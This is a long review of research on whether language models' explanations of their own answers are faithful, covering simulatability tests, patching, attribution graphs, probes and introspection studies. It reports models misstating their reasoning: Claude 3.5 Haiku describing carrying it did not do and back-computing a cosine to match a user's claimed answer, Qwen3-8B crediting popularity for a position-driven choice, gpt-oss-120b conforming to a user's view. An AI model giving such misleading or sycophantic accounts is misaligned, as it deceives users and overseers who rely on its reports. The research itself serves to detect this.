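An explanation might improve predictions without describing the model's computation. The swapped explanations test this well because their writers had no access to the computation they were supposed to explain. They still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, scoring 28% to 33% against 30% to 36% for the models' own explanations.

An outsider's explanations may help because different models weigh the facts of a case in similar ways, so the outsider's reasons are partly true of the model being predicted. Another possible reason is that any sensible discussion of a case helps the predictor. Without an explanation, predictors were too ready to assume that a changed case meant a changed answer. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations and 12% to 20% of the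 time with them. Mayne and colleagues count this improvement as a benefit of explanations, but a text that only made the first answer sound well founded might have the same effect. The few-point advantage of a model's own explanations over an outsider's is therefore better evidence of faithfulness than the total gain of 11% to 37%.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found a similar pattern in a different task. Three small models answered questions about a passage, and a predictor guessed their answers to other questions about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the predictor's accuracy.

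| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| An explanation written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The highest-scoring evidence, rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| The single word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Llama's chain of thought added 24.0 points when the predictor was guessing Llama's answers and 18.2 on average when it was guessing the other models' answers. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the passage rather than about Llama. Some chains may even have revealed the answer. In Hong and Roth's example of a helpful chain, the follow-up question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning already includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention that office.

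### The choice of cases

The score also depends on which second cases the experimenters choose. Mayne and colleagues took theirs from the datasets, choosing cases that differed from the first in at most two features, because invented cases can be implausible or impossible. An earlier method, which changed one feature at a time, produced an executive earning less than $3,000 a month and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. If the second case differs too much from the first, the predictor also has to guess what the model knows about the world. In a test with one model, Qwen 3 32B, NSG fell steadily as the experimenters allowed more features to differ.

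NSG varied widely by subject. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving-car dilemmas. Explanations of the dilemmas made predictions worse for six of the 18 models, including Gemma 3 12B, which scored −30.4%. Two models also explained their answers to questions about social stereotypes, and scored 2.9% and 9.4%.

Karvonen and colleagues chose different cases and found no benefit. They started with real conversations between users and chatbots, and had an AI agent look for surprising behaviour. The agent then edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one conversation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it misstated the range of numbers the function returns. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the original names had caused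 most of the errors.

Five predictor models then judged whether edits like this would change a model's behaviour. They were no more accurate when they also saw explanations from the two models tested, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, than when they saw only the conversation.

Another example resembles the experiment in which shoppers chose the right-most stockings and denied that position had mattered. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, but its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the agent moved the show to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 attempts.

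Karvonen and colleagues suggest that their result differs from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks differ. A medical record with about ten features already lists the possible reasons, so the model only has to pick out the ones that mattered. In a long conversation, the cause may be a parameter name that nobody would think to mention. The agent also looked specifically for behaviour that seemed odd, which is probably harder to explain than typical behaviour. Neither experiment therefore measures how much explanations help predict a model's behaviour in ordinary use.

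### The choice of predictor, and chance

Stronger predictors benefit less from explanations because they guess better without them. Dividing the gain by the room for improvement only partly corrects for this. The last column of this table applies the NSG formula to the accuracies that Mayne and colleagues report for each predictor.

| Predictor | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG |
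|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 34% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 33% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 36% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 23% |

None of these predictors was among the strongest models available, and a stronger one might gain even less from the explanations. The predictors agreed fairly well on which models gave more helpful explanations, scoring 0.75 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1. NSG is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring faithfulness in absolute terms.

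A model that answers the same question differently on different runs also can't be predicted perfectly. To measure this effect, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer every question many times and calculated the score of an ideal predictor, which always gives the model's most common answer. That predictor would score 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, but the actual scores were 35.6% and 34.9%. Random variation explains less than half of the shortfall from a perfect score.

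An explanation also earns no credit on this test for honestly reporting uncertainty. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equivalent. That explanation may have been entirely faithful, but it doesn't help predict what the model will do.

### Objections to altered inputs

Herrewijnen and colleagues object to tests based on altered inputs because of random variation, sensitivity to wording and stored knowledge. They add that artificial inputs may contain patterns that a model can exploit. They deliberately leave simulatability out of their discussion, but the first three objections could apply to NSG too.

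Mayne and colleagues accounted for random variation by measuring it. They also tried three versions of the instructions with one model and got similar scores, from 26% to 30%. The average was therefore stable across these wordings, but some individual answers may still have changed because of the wording rather than the patient's age or blood pressure.

Stored knowledge is less of a problem than in deletion tests, because the second case is a complete description. But models did occasionally recognise the material. Four of Gemini 3 Pro's explanations mentioned that a patient seemed to come from a well-known diabetes dataset. The objection to artificial inputs applies mainly to the self-driving-car dilemmas, which a program generated, and the employee records, which are also synthetic.

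### Training models to be predictable

If an explanation's value to a predictor is measurable, developers can also train for it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, did this with earlier models, and penalised explanations that simply gave away the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, apply the idea to the reasoning of large language models. Their method has five steps:

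1. Create pairs of related questions. In one version, the two differ only by a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In the other, a language model writes a related question, for example by replacing "most" with "least".
2. Have the model answer both, and keep its reasoning for the first.
3. Ask a second model, the simulator, to predict the other answer from that reasoning.
4. If the prediction is wrong, have the model rewrite its reasoning, up to ten times, until the simulator gets it right.
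5. Train the model to make the successful reasoning more likely and the unsuccessful reasoning less likely, then repeat.

The training does not discourage a model from following hints. It rewards reasoning that reveals when a hint made the difference and doesn't blame the hint when it made none. To measure both, Hase and Potts use

score = √[ detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate) ]

A model whose explanations always named the hint as the cause of its answer would have detection and false-alarm rates of 100%, so it would score 0.

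The gains with hints were large, at about 35 points. In a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator detected 12% of the hints' effects before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. In one question, a woman had eaten her husband's last doughnut, and the user suggested it was no big deal. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed without mentioning the user's opinion in its argument. Afterwards, it reasoned that most people would judge the act unacceptable and then wrote, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

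Rewriting the reasoning was about five times faster than only rewarding good attempts. The training also worked for persuasive hints the model had not seen, but it worked much less well for hints against an option, such as a note marking it incorrect. For those hints, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

With generic question pairs, the simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and not at all on a broad set of exam questions. Training on hints did not carry over to generic pairs, or vice versa, so the models had not learned to explain themselves in general. The method also usually lowered accuracy on the tasks themselves by 1 or 2 points.

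On two of the four sets of generic questions, predictions improved because the model's answers had become more consistent, not because its reasoning had become more informative. *Self-CTRL* (2026) does something similar on purpose, training a model's explanations to match its behaviour, its behaviour to match the principles it states, or both. Training only the explanations raised NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the behaviour can also make an explanation true, but it does so by changing the model. That may be welcome if the stated principles are good, but it doesn't show why the earlier model acted as it did.

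Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their surprising behaviour, using the causes that the agent's experiments had identified. The new explanations helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate than they were with the conversation alone. The trained models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but those causes were often wrong.

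## Can a look inside the model check its explanation?

If a model's diagnosis changes when someone changes the patient's age, age mattered. But this doesn't show which steps led from the age to the diagnosis, and explanations often describe those steps. To check such a description, researchers have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which computes new activations for every word. Researchers can read these activations, and they can also replace them or switch them off to see what happens to the output.

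### Swapping one internal state for another

Activation patching replaces part of a model's internal state with the state from another input. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, who trained models to predict the results of such experiments, illustrate it with two prompts:

1. Run the model on "Paris is the capital of" and record its answer, "France".
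2. Run it on "Rome is the capital of" and save the activations.
3. Run it on the Paris prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and one word with the saved activation from the same place in the Rome run.
4. Measure how much the output has changed from step 1.

If x is the Paris prompt and x′ the Rome prompt, the measured effect is

effect = d( M(x), M(x; h(x) ← h(x′)) )

M is the model's output, h is the activation at the chosen layer and word, the arrow marks the replacement, and d measures the difference between the two outputs. If the answer changes to "Italy", the replaced activation carried information about which city the prompt named. *PatchLens* (2026) explains that if nothing changes, the relevant information was somewhere else. Researchers therefore repeat the experiment across many layers, words and pairs of prompts.

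Researchers often report the effect of patching as a share of the difference between the two original runs. Suppose the probability of "Italy" is 2% in the Paris run, 90% in the Rome run and 68% after patching. The patch has recovered (68 − 2) / (90 − 2), or 75%, of the difference.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from an Italian translation shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Similarly, comparing the Paris and Rome prompts can't show how the model recognises that it has to name a country, because it has to do so in both.

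### Mapping the influences on one word

Patching works best when researchers already suspect where to look. An attribution graph instead maps many of the influences on one output word at once. This method is different from the attribution graphs that link sentences of written reasoning. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version that Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024.

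A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things. Ameisen's team therefore trained a substitute for Haiku's neurons, made of 30 million "features" that are mostly inactive and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then explain a word in these steps:

1. Record which features are active on the prompt.
2. Add error terms for whatever the features fail to reproduce, and hold the attention weights fixed.
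3. Calculate the direct influence of each active feature on each later one, which is its activity multiplied by the weight of the connection between them.
4. Remove the features and connections that matter little, then label the rest and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or add features in the real model, and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut from Dallas straight to Austin. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento". So Haiku did use Texas as an intermediate step, although the prompt never mentions it.

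### What the graphs showed about stated reasons

One medical case supports the model's explanation. A woman who was 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure, abdominal pain and raised liver enzymes, and Haiku had to choose one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt did not contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before Haiku answered. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, which would point to a disease of the gallbladder or bile ducts.

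The best-known case contradicts the model. Haiku correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When the researchers asked how it got that, it described the schoolbook method. It had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens. The graph shows something else:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92.
- Another path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5.

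Later features combine the two results to get 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. Another path has intermediate precision.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing groups of features. When they suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. Suppressing "ends in 9" should likewise have made it add 6 and 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

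The answer 98 doesn't rule out carrying, because 9 + 9 would also carry a 1 and leave the tens digit at 9. Suppressing the last-digit features left the size path mostly intact, and suppressing the size features didn't affect the last-digit path, which is better evidence against carrying. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the last digits, so the two could not be separated this way. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add through a different process.

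The graph still leaves out a lot. The available figures describe the method in general, not this particular sum. Haiku's features reproduced the activity they replaced, with a normalised error of 21.7% (a perfect copy would have 0%). When Ameisen and colleagues replaced a smaller model's neurons with features, without adding error terms, the most likely next word stayed the same in only 50% of test cases. Removing minor features and connections typically loses another 20% of the behaviour explained. The model may therefore carry out steps that are missing from a graph.

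A stated step is easier to refute if the graph shows what the model did instead. In another problem, Haiku had to multiply cos(23423) by 5, and the user claimed to have got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, but according to the graph, it had got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for "4", "5" or "divide by 5" moved its value for the cosine away from 0.8, and when the user suggested a different result, Haiku's written reasoning led to that one.

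Some explanations have been neither confirmed nor refuted this way. For a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku chose to ask about chest pain, and said it did so partly because chest pain could indicate a life-threatening condition. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether that consideration had influenced the choice.

### Testing the account of the mechanism

Researchers call the part of a model that they hold responsible for a behaviour a circuit. Their description of it is itself an explanation and needs its own test of faithfulness. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define two scores, each averaged over many inputs:

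sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit switched off / normal performance

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit switched off / normal performance)

A high score is good for both sufficiency and necessity, unlike in the deletion test that is also called sufficiency. The two scores can differ for the same reason as in the example of the bank that accepts either a guarantor or collateral. If two circuits can each produce the answer alone, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of behavioural variance, but they cite no source.

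The scores also depend on how researchers switch a component off. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists several methods: setting the component's activation to zero, replacing it with its average over many inputs, or replacing it with its value on a different input. Zero is an arbitrary choice because the component's normal value may be something else.

The choice of replacement activations can change whether a circuit appears faithful. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) describes a circuit for reciting memorised text that contained only 0.43% of the model's connections. The circuit scored 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness when the replacement activations came from specially constructed contrasting texts, but it did poorly when they were zeros or averages. The paper's explanation is that zeros and averages often create internal states too unusual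 for the model to process normally, much as greyed-out pixels disrupt an image classifier.

The circuit may also have been incomplete. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) points out that patching between two prompts misses any component that is equally active in both. Replacing activations with averages can reveal such a component. A circuit for the Paris and Rome prompts could therefore get a high score even if it lacked the part that recognises a request for a country. It would explain why the model answered "France" rather than "Italy", but not why it named a country at all.

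Some newer methods are less sensitive to the choice of replacement value. In GPT-2 small, an early language model, some components take over when others fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared ways of finding these backups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Switching off one component at a time scored 0.603 with zeros as the replacement and 0.753 with averages. The paper's own method, which looks for backups while other components are also off, scored between 0.941 and 0.974 across four kinds of replacement. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looks for circuits that provably stay faithful across a range of replacement values.

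### When the labels are wrong

An accurate graph still gives a false explanation if its features are mislabeled. Because there are millions of features, researchers often have a language model label each one based on the texts that activate it. They can test a label by having another language model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new texts. Li and colleagues tested existing labels for 1,550 features of Llama 3.1 8B this way. The labels scored 43.3, where 100 would mean that predicted and actual activity correlated perfectly. Part of the shortfall may come from the predicting model, but labels this weak are a poor basis for judging a model's stated reason.

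People make mistakes too. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The sum 37 + 58 = 95 fits the first description but not the second. The researchers found the error because they could check every feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. There is no such complete list of inputs for features about refusing a request or diagnosing a disease.

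A label can also be right in general but misleading in a particular case. One feature in the Dallas graph responds to text about law and government in Texas, but only its connection with Texas mattered in that graph. *ADAG* (2026) automates grouping and describing features, which earlier researchers did by hand, so such errors could become harder to notice.

### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from activations

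An attribution graph explains one word, but a chain of thought may contain thousands, so several groups have trained probes to judge written reasoning. Probes are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. They learn from labelled examples, so their accuracy means little unless we know where the labels came from.

*Drop the Act* (2026) trained probes to detect reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already settled. The labels came from interrupting the model and forcing it to answer early. On four sets of tasks, the probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one with probability 0.924 to 0.991. The probes detect such reasoning well, but the reasoning can still be faithful.

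Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, tried to detect unfaithfulness itself. Their method, VERITAS, translates a model's activations into the words they make it more likely to produce later. It compares faithful and unfaithful chains of thought for the same question and finds the words that best distinguish them, such as "provided" and "assess". A classifier then judges new chains by the strength of these words across the model's layers and from the beginning of the chain to its end.

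The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Source of the chains | Number | Unfaithful | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with misleading hints | 1,016 | 88% | 0.852 | 0.884 |
| Algebra problems | 354 | 23% | 0.765 | 0.720 |
| Logic questions | 400 | 32% | 0.719 | 0.688 |
| Common misconceptions | 389 | 28% | 0.768 | 0.773 |
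| Hard biomedical questions | 161 | 40% | 0.641 | 0.621 |

The averages are 0.749 and 0.737, compared with 0.655 and 0.644 for the best rival methods. Language models that read only the text averaged about 0.58 and 0.50, but they were small, with 7 or 8 billion weights.

In the first row, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges the hint, so, as in the hint test, reasoning that is only incomplete can be labelled unfaithful. In the other rows, the labels are only human judgements, although the experts agreed well with one another.

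A more serious problem is that Wang and colleagues fed finished chains into Qwen3 and Llama, although other models had written most of them. The activations therefore mostly show how one model processes another's text. They may reveal signs of unfaithfulness in the wording, but not a cause that the original model left out of the chain.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested a probe without anyone having to label the reasoning. The experimenters removed a news article from a forecasting model's input or added distracting material, then compared the shift in the forecast with the shift in the probe's reading. Both moved in the same direction in 83.6% of 1,792 cases. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the forecast but the written reasoning didn't reflect the change, and the probe moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these. This shows that the activations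 contain information missing from the text. But the comparison needs both versions of the input, so it doesn't show that the probe could flag a single suspicious forecast.

Other studies use probes to compare a model's internal representations with what it writes. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, gave seven models maths problems, many of them unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. One probe predicted whether a problem was solvable, scoring 0.655 to 0.872 on the same ranking measure as in *Drop the Act*. Another predicted whether the model would treat the problem as solvable in its reasoning, scoring 0.831 to 0.937. The second probe's readings differed more than the first's between cases where a model invented a solution to an impossible problem and cases where it declined. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the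 fault lies mainly in what the model expresses, not in its knowledge. However, their label for "knowledge" is whether the problem is actually solvable, and a probe can find information that the model does not use, as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes.

Probes may still be useful as warnings. Xiros and colleagues cite an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would use a hint. The probes did this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* cautions, though, that probes get worse on material unlike their training examples.

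### Cost, coverage and expertise

Patching every connection in a large model takes a separate run for each one. A faster method estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, but Barez and colleagues note that it can miss the effects of components that work together. Studying even one prompt with an attribution graph first requires building a set of features, which takes a lot of compute.

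Even then, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One common reason is that the graphs don't show how the model computes its attention weights. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. A later post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread adds some of these missing computations.

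Reading a graph also takes practice. Even with minor parts removed, it often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections. Ameisen and colleagues show that simplifying it further makes it less complete. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87 out of 1, while a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. *PatchLens* adapts patching for people without this training, but they would still need access to the model's activations, which a doctor or patient using a commercial chatbot does not have.

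## Does a model know its own workings better than an outsider?

Asking a model why it gave an answer takes much less work than drawing an attribution graph, and anyone with a chatbot can do it. But the reply is better than an outsider's guess only if the model can draw on information about its own workings that an observer of its behaviour lacks. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behaviour. Li and colleagues propose a testable hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own internal computations does so more accurately than a different model trained to explain those same computations.

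If a model has no privileged access to its own workings, its self-explanation is a guess that any broadly trained model could make. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it "carried the 1" seems to be such a guess, since someone who had never seen Haiku add could have written it.

There is a good argument for expecting a model to know its own workings no better than an outsider does. A language model produces its explanations the same way it produces its answers, by predicting text. A reply to the LessWrong post *skepticism about introspection in llms* points out that the training text includes many people describing their own thoughts. Predicting such descriptions trains a model to act like someone who introspects. It would teach the model to examine itself only if the model's processes were so similar to human ones that self-examination was the easiest way to imitate people.

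The argument doesn't rule out privileged access, however. When a model explains an answer, it can still draw on the internal states it computed while reading the question. Researchers have therefore tested three claims, which are easy to confuse:

- The model has information about its workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks.
- Training can teach the model to report such information.
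- The model monitors itself, meaning that it represents facts about its own states, such as "I am guessing".

A model could have the information without being able to report it, and could report it without monitoring itself.

### Guessing the temperature

A model's temperature setting controls how random its word choices are. Comşa and Shanahan asked models to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether their temperature was high or low. They treated a correct judgement as a simple form of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, repeated the test with four models, but sometimes asked for a "factual" or a "crazy" sentence. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. Other models that saw only the request and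 the sentence judged the temperature just as well, and none of these judgements were more accurate than chance.

Song and colleagues compare the original test to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. Song and colleagues propose counting a self-report as introspection only if it is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation.

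Temperature is an unusually hard case, though, because the software applies it after the network has calculated the probabilities for the next word. The network can infer the setting only from the words already chosen. Failure on this test is therefore weak evidence about whether a model can report states that do exist inside the network.

### Predicting its own answers

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) compared models with outsiders that had learned from the same evidence. One question was what the second letter of a model's response would be if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

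"Looking Inward" (Binder et al., 2024) tested whether a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model can. Llama 3.1 70B was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and GPT-4o was trained on the same number and mix of examples about Llama. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o scored 49.4% on itself and Llama scored 36.6% on GPT-4o, so the advantage wasn't due to one model being more capable. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at about 35%.

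In a second experiment, researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. Where its answers had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own answers matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a similar effect in models trained to explain themselves. Their explanations matched their own changed behaviour better than the behaviour they had been trained to describe.

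Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict a property of its response to a prompt, such as the second letter, a model would first compute the response internally and then work out the property. This would explain why the models failed to predict the main character of a story they would write, or whether a film review would be positive, because such responses are too long to compute internally before answering.

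Self-simulation gives a model a real advantage over an outsider, but it lets the model predict only what it would answer, not why. Running the model on the prompt would give the same information. The advantage disappeared when Binder and colleagues tested something closer to an explanation. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether challenges such as "Are you sure?" would influence its answers, while GPT-4o, trained on the same data about Llama, scored 76.5%.

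Karvonen and colleagues found no advantage for self-prediction either. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour and each other's. For both models, the outsider did as well as the model itself.

A model may also predict itself better than an outsider does because the two models differ. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises this objection to comparisons between models with different training data or built-in tendencies. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reports that similarity between models accounted for most of the advantage of self-reports in Song and colleagues' tests of judgements about language. If a closely related model can predict a model almost as well as the model predicts itself, the advantage may come from responding similarly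 to the same prompt. The same objection applies to the experiments of Mayne and colleagues, where models' own explanations beat outsiders' by a few points.

### Reporting how it weighs a choice

An explanation should describe what led to a choice, and Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested this more directly. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character chose between options with five attributes, such as ceiling height, and preferred the option with the higher

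score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's attributes and w₁ to w₅ are random weights between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The models received 50 choices by each character but not the weights.

The experimenters estimated each model's actual weights from new choices it made and, in separate conversations, asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. Stated and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the training reported weights that correlated with the trained models' actual weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about flats does not explain the result.

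Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to state the weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For new characters whose preferences the models had to imagine, they rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. These correlations approach the accuracy of people choosing between rental homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. But another model might also guess many of the new characters' weights from common sense, and the experiment included no outsider for comparison.

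These results show that training can make a model's reports about its decisions more accurate, but not that the model examines its decision process when asked. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that learning to choose as Macbeth would may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's preferences, without any "looking inward". This may not matter for explaining a choice, as long as the description stays accurate when the behaviour changes.

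### Training a model to explain its activations

Li and colleagues went further and trained models to describe internal computations. They call the model under study the target and the model that describes it the explainer. Interpretability methods supply the correct answers to three kinds of question:

- *What does this part of the internal state represent?* The answer is a short label, such as "city names", for the inputs that activate it.
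- *What would happen if we replaced an activation?* The experimenters patch the target and record whether its output changes, and to what.
- *What would happen if we removed part of the input?* They delete a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question and record the new answer.

The explainer then learns to give these answers itself. For a question q, training minimises

loss = −average over q of log p( T(M, q) | q )

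where M is the target, T(M, q) is the answer from the interpretability method and p is the probability that the explainer gives it. If the question concerns an activation, the experimenters insert that activation into the explainer's input as though it were a word. If the two models' activations differ in size, they add a translation step, which they train along with the explainer.

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B as the target and labelled features of its activations as training examples. The explainers had to describe features they had not seen and whole activations from ordinary text, which were unlike the training examples. The scores measure how well another model could predict the actual activity from each description, with 100 for a perfect correlation.

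| Explainer | New features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with translation prepared in advance | 45.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with translation starting at random | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training, best of five attempts | 36.4 | 43.3 |
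| Copying the label of the most similar training feature | 33.7 | 38.9 |

The target model explained its own whole activations much better than a model with almost nine times as many weights did, scoring 49.7 against 33.8. Even without training, its best attempts scored higher than the larger model. With 0.8% of the training data, it reached 71% to 89% of its final scores across the measures, while Qwen reached 24% to 66% of its own.

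The table also shows the limits of this advantage. On new features, the 70B model did as well as the target. Llama 3 8B, a different model from the same family, matched the target on both tests. Preparing the translation in advance also raised the 70B model's score on whole activations from 12.6 to 33.8. Li and colleagues conclude that the more similar two models' activations are, the better one can explain the other. All the explainers received the same activations, so the target's advantage here came from reading them better, not from having extra information.

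For the other two kinds of question, Qwen3-8B was the target. After training, it predicted the exact result of patching 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. For removing a hint, Qwen scored 83.4% and Llama 58.1%. Before training, Qwen scored 5.0% on patching and 8.9% on hint removal.

The large advantage with hints was measured on a different task from those Binder and colleagues used, which may be why the findings seem to conflict. Qwen could say what its answer would become without the hint largely by answering the question itself, while Llama had to learn which questions Qwen got wrong and how. Self-simulation could therefore explain much of this advantage too.

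The explainer is a retrained copy of the target model, which stays unchanged, so these are not quite a model's explanations of itself. A developer could still use such a copy to get quick answers about the original, but Li and colleagues recommend checking those answers with direct experiments when the stakes are high.

### Noticing an inserted concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice changes to their own current state, without special training for the task. The experiment has four steps:

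1. Record a model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject a "thought" into its activations.
3. Add the concept to its activations on some trials and leave them alone on others.
4. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and what the thought is about.

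At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. In successful trials, it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the injections did not make the model start answering yes.

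That check is necessary because smaller models can fail it. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer yes to any question, including "Can humans breathe underwater?". This bias toward yes fully explained the model's apparent detection of injected thoughts.

Opus 4.1 still failed on most trials, sometimes mentioning the injected concept while denying that it detected one. After an injection of "ocean", it wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Even its correct reports contained details that it may have invented, such as an injected thought feeling "overly intense".

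In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that a model can have information long before it can report it. They disturbed the activations for one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. Early in the training of a model with 32 billion weights, a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were right 11.1% of the time, no better than chance. By the end of its basic training, the model scored 89.6%, but only 37.7% when they disturbed a later layer, so a low score in one set-up doesn't show that a model can't do the task.

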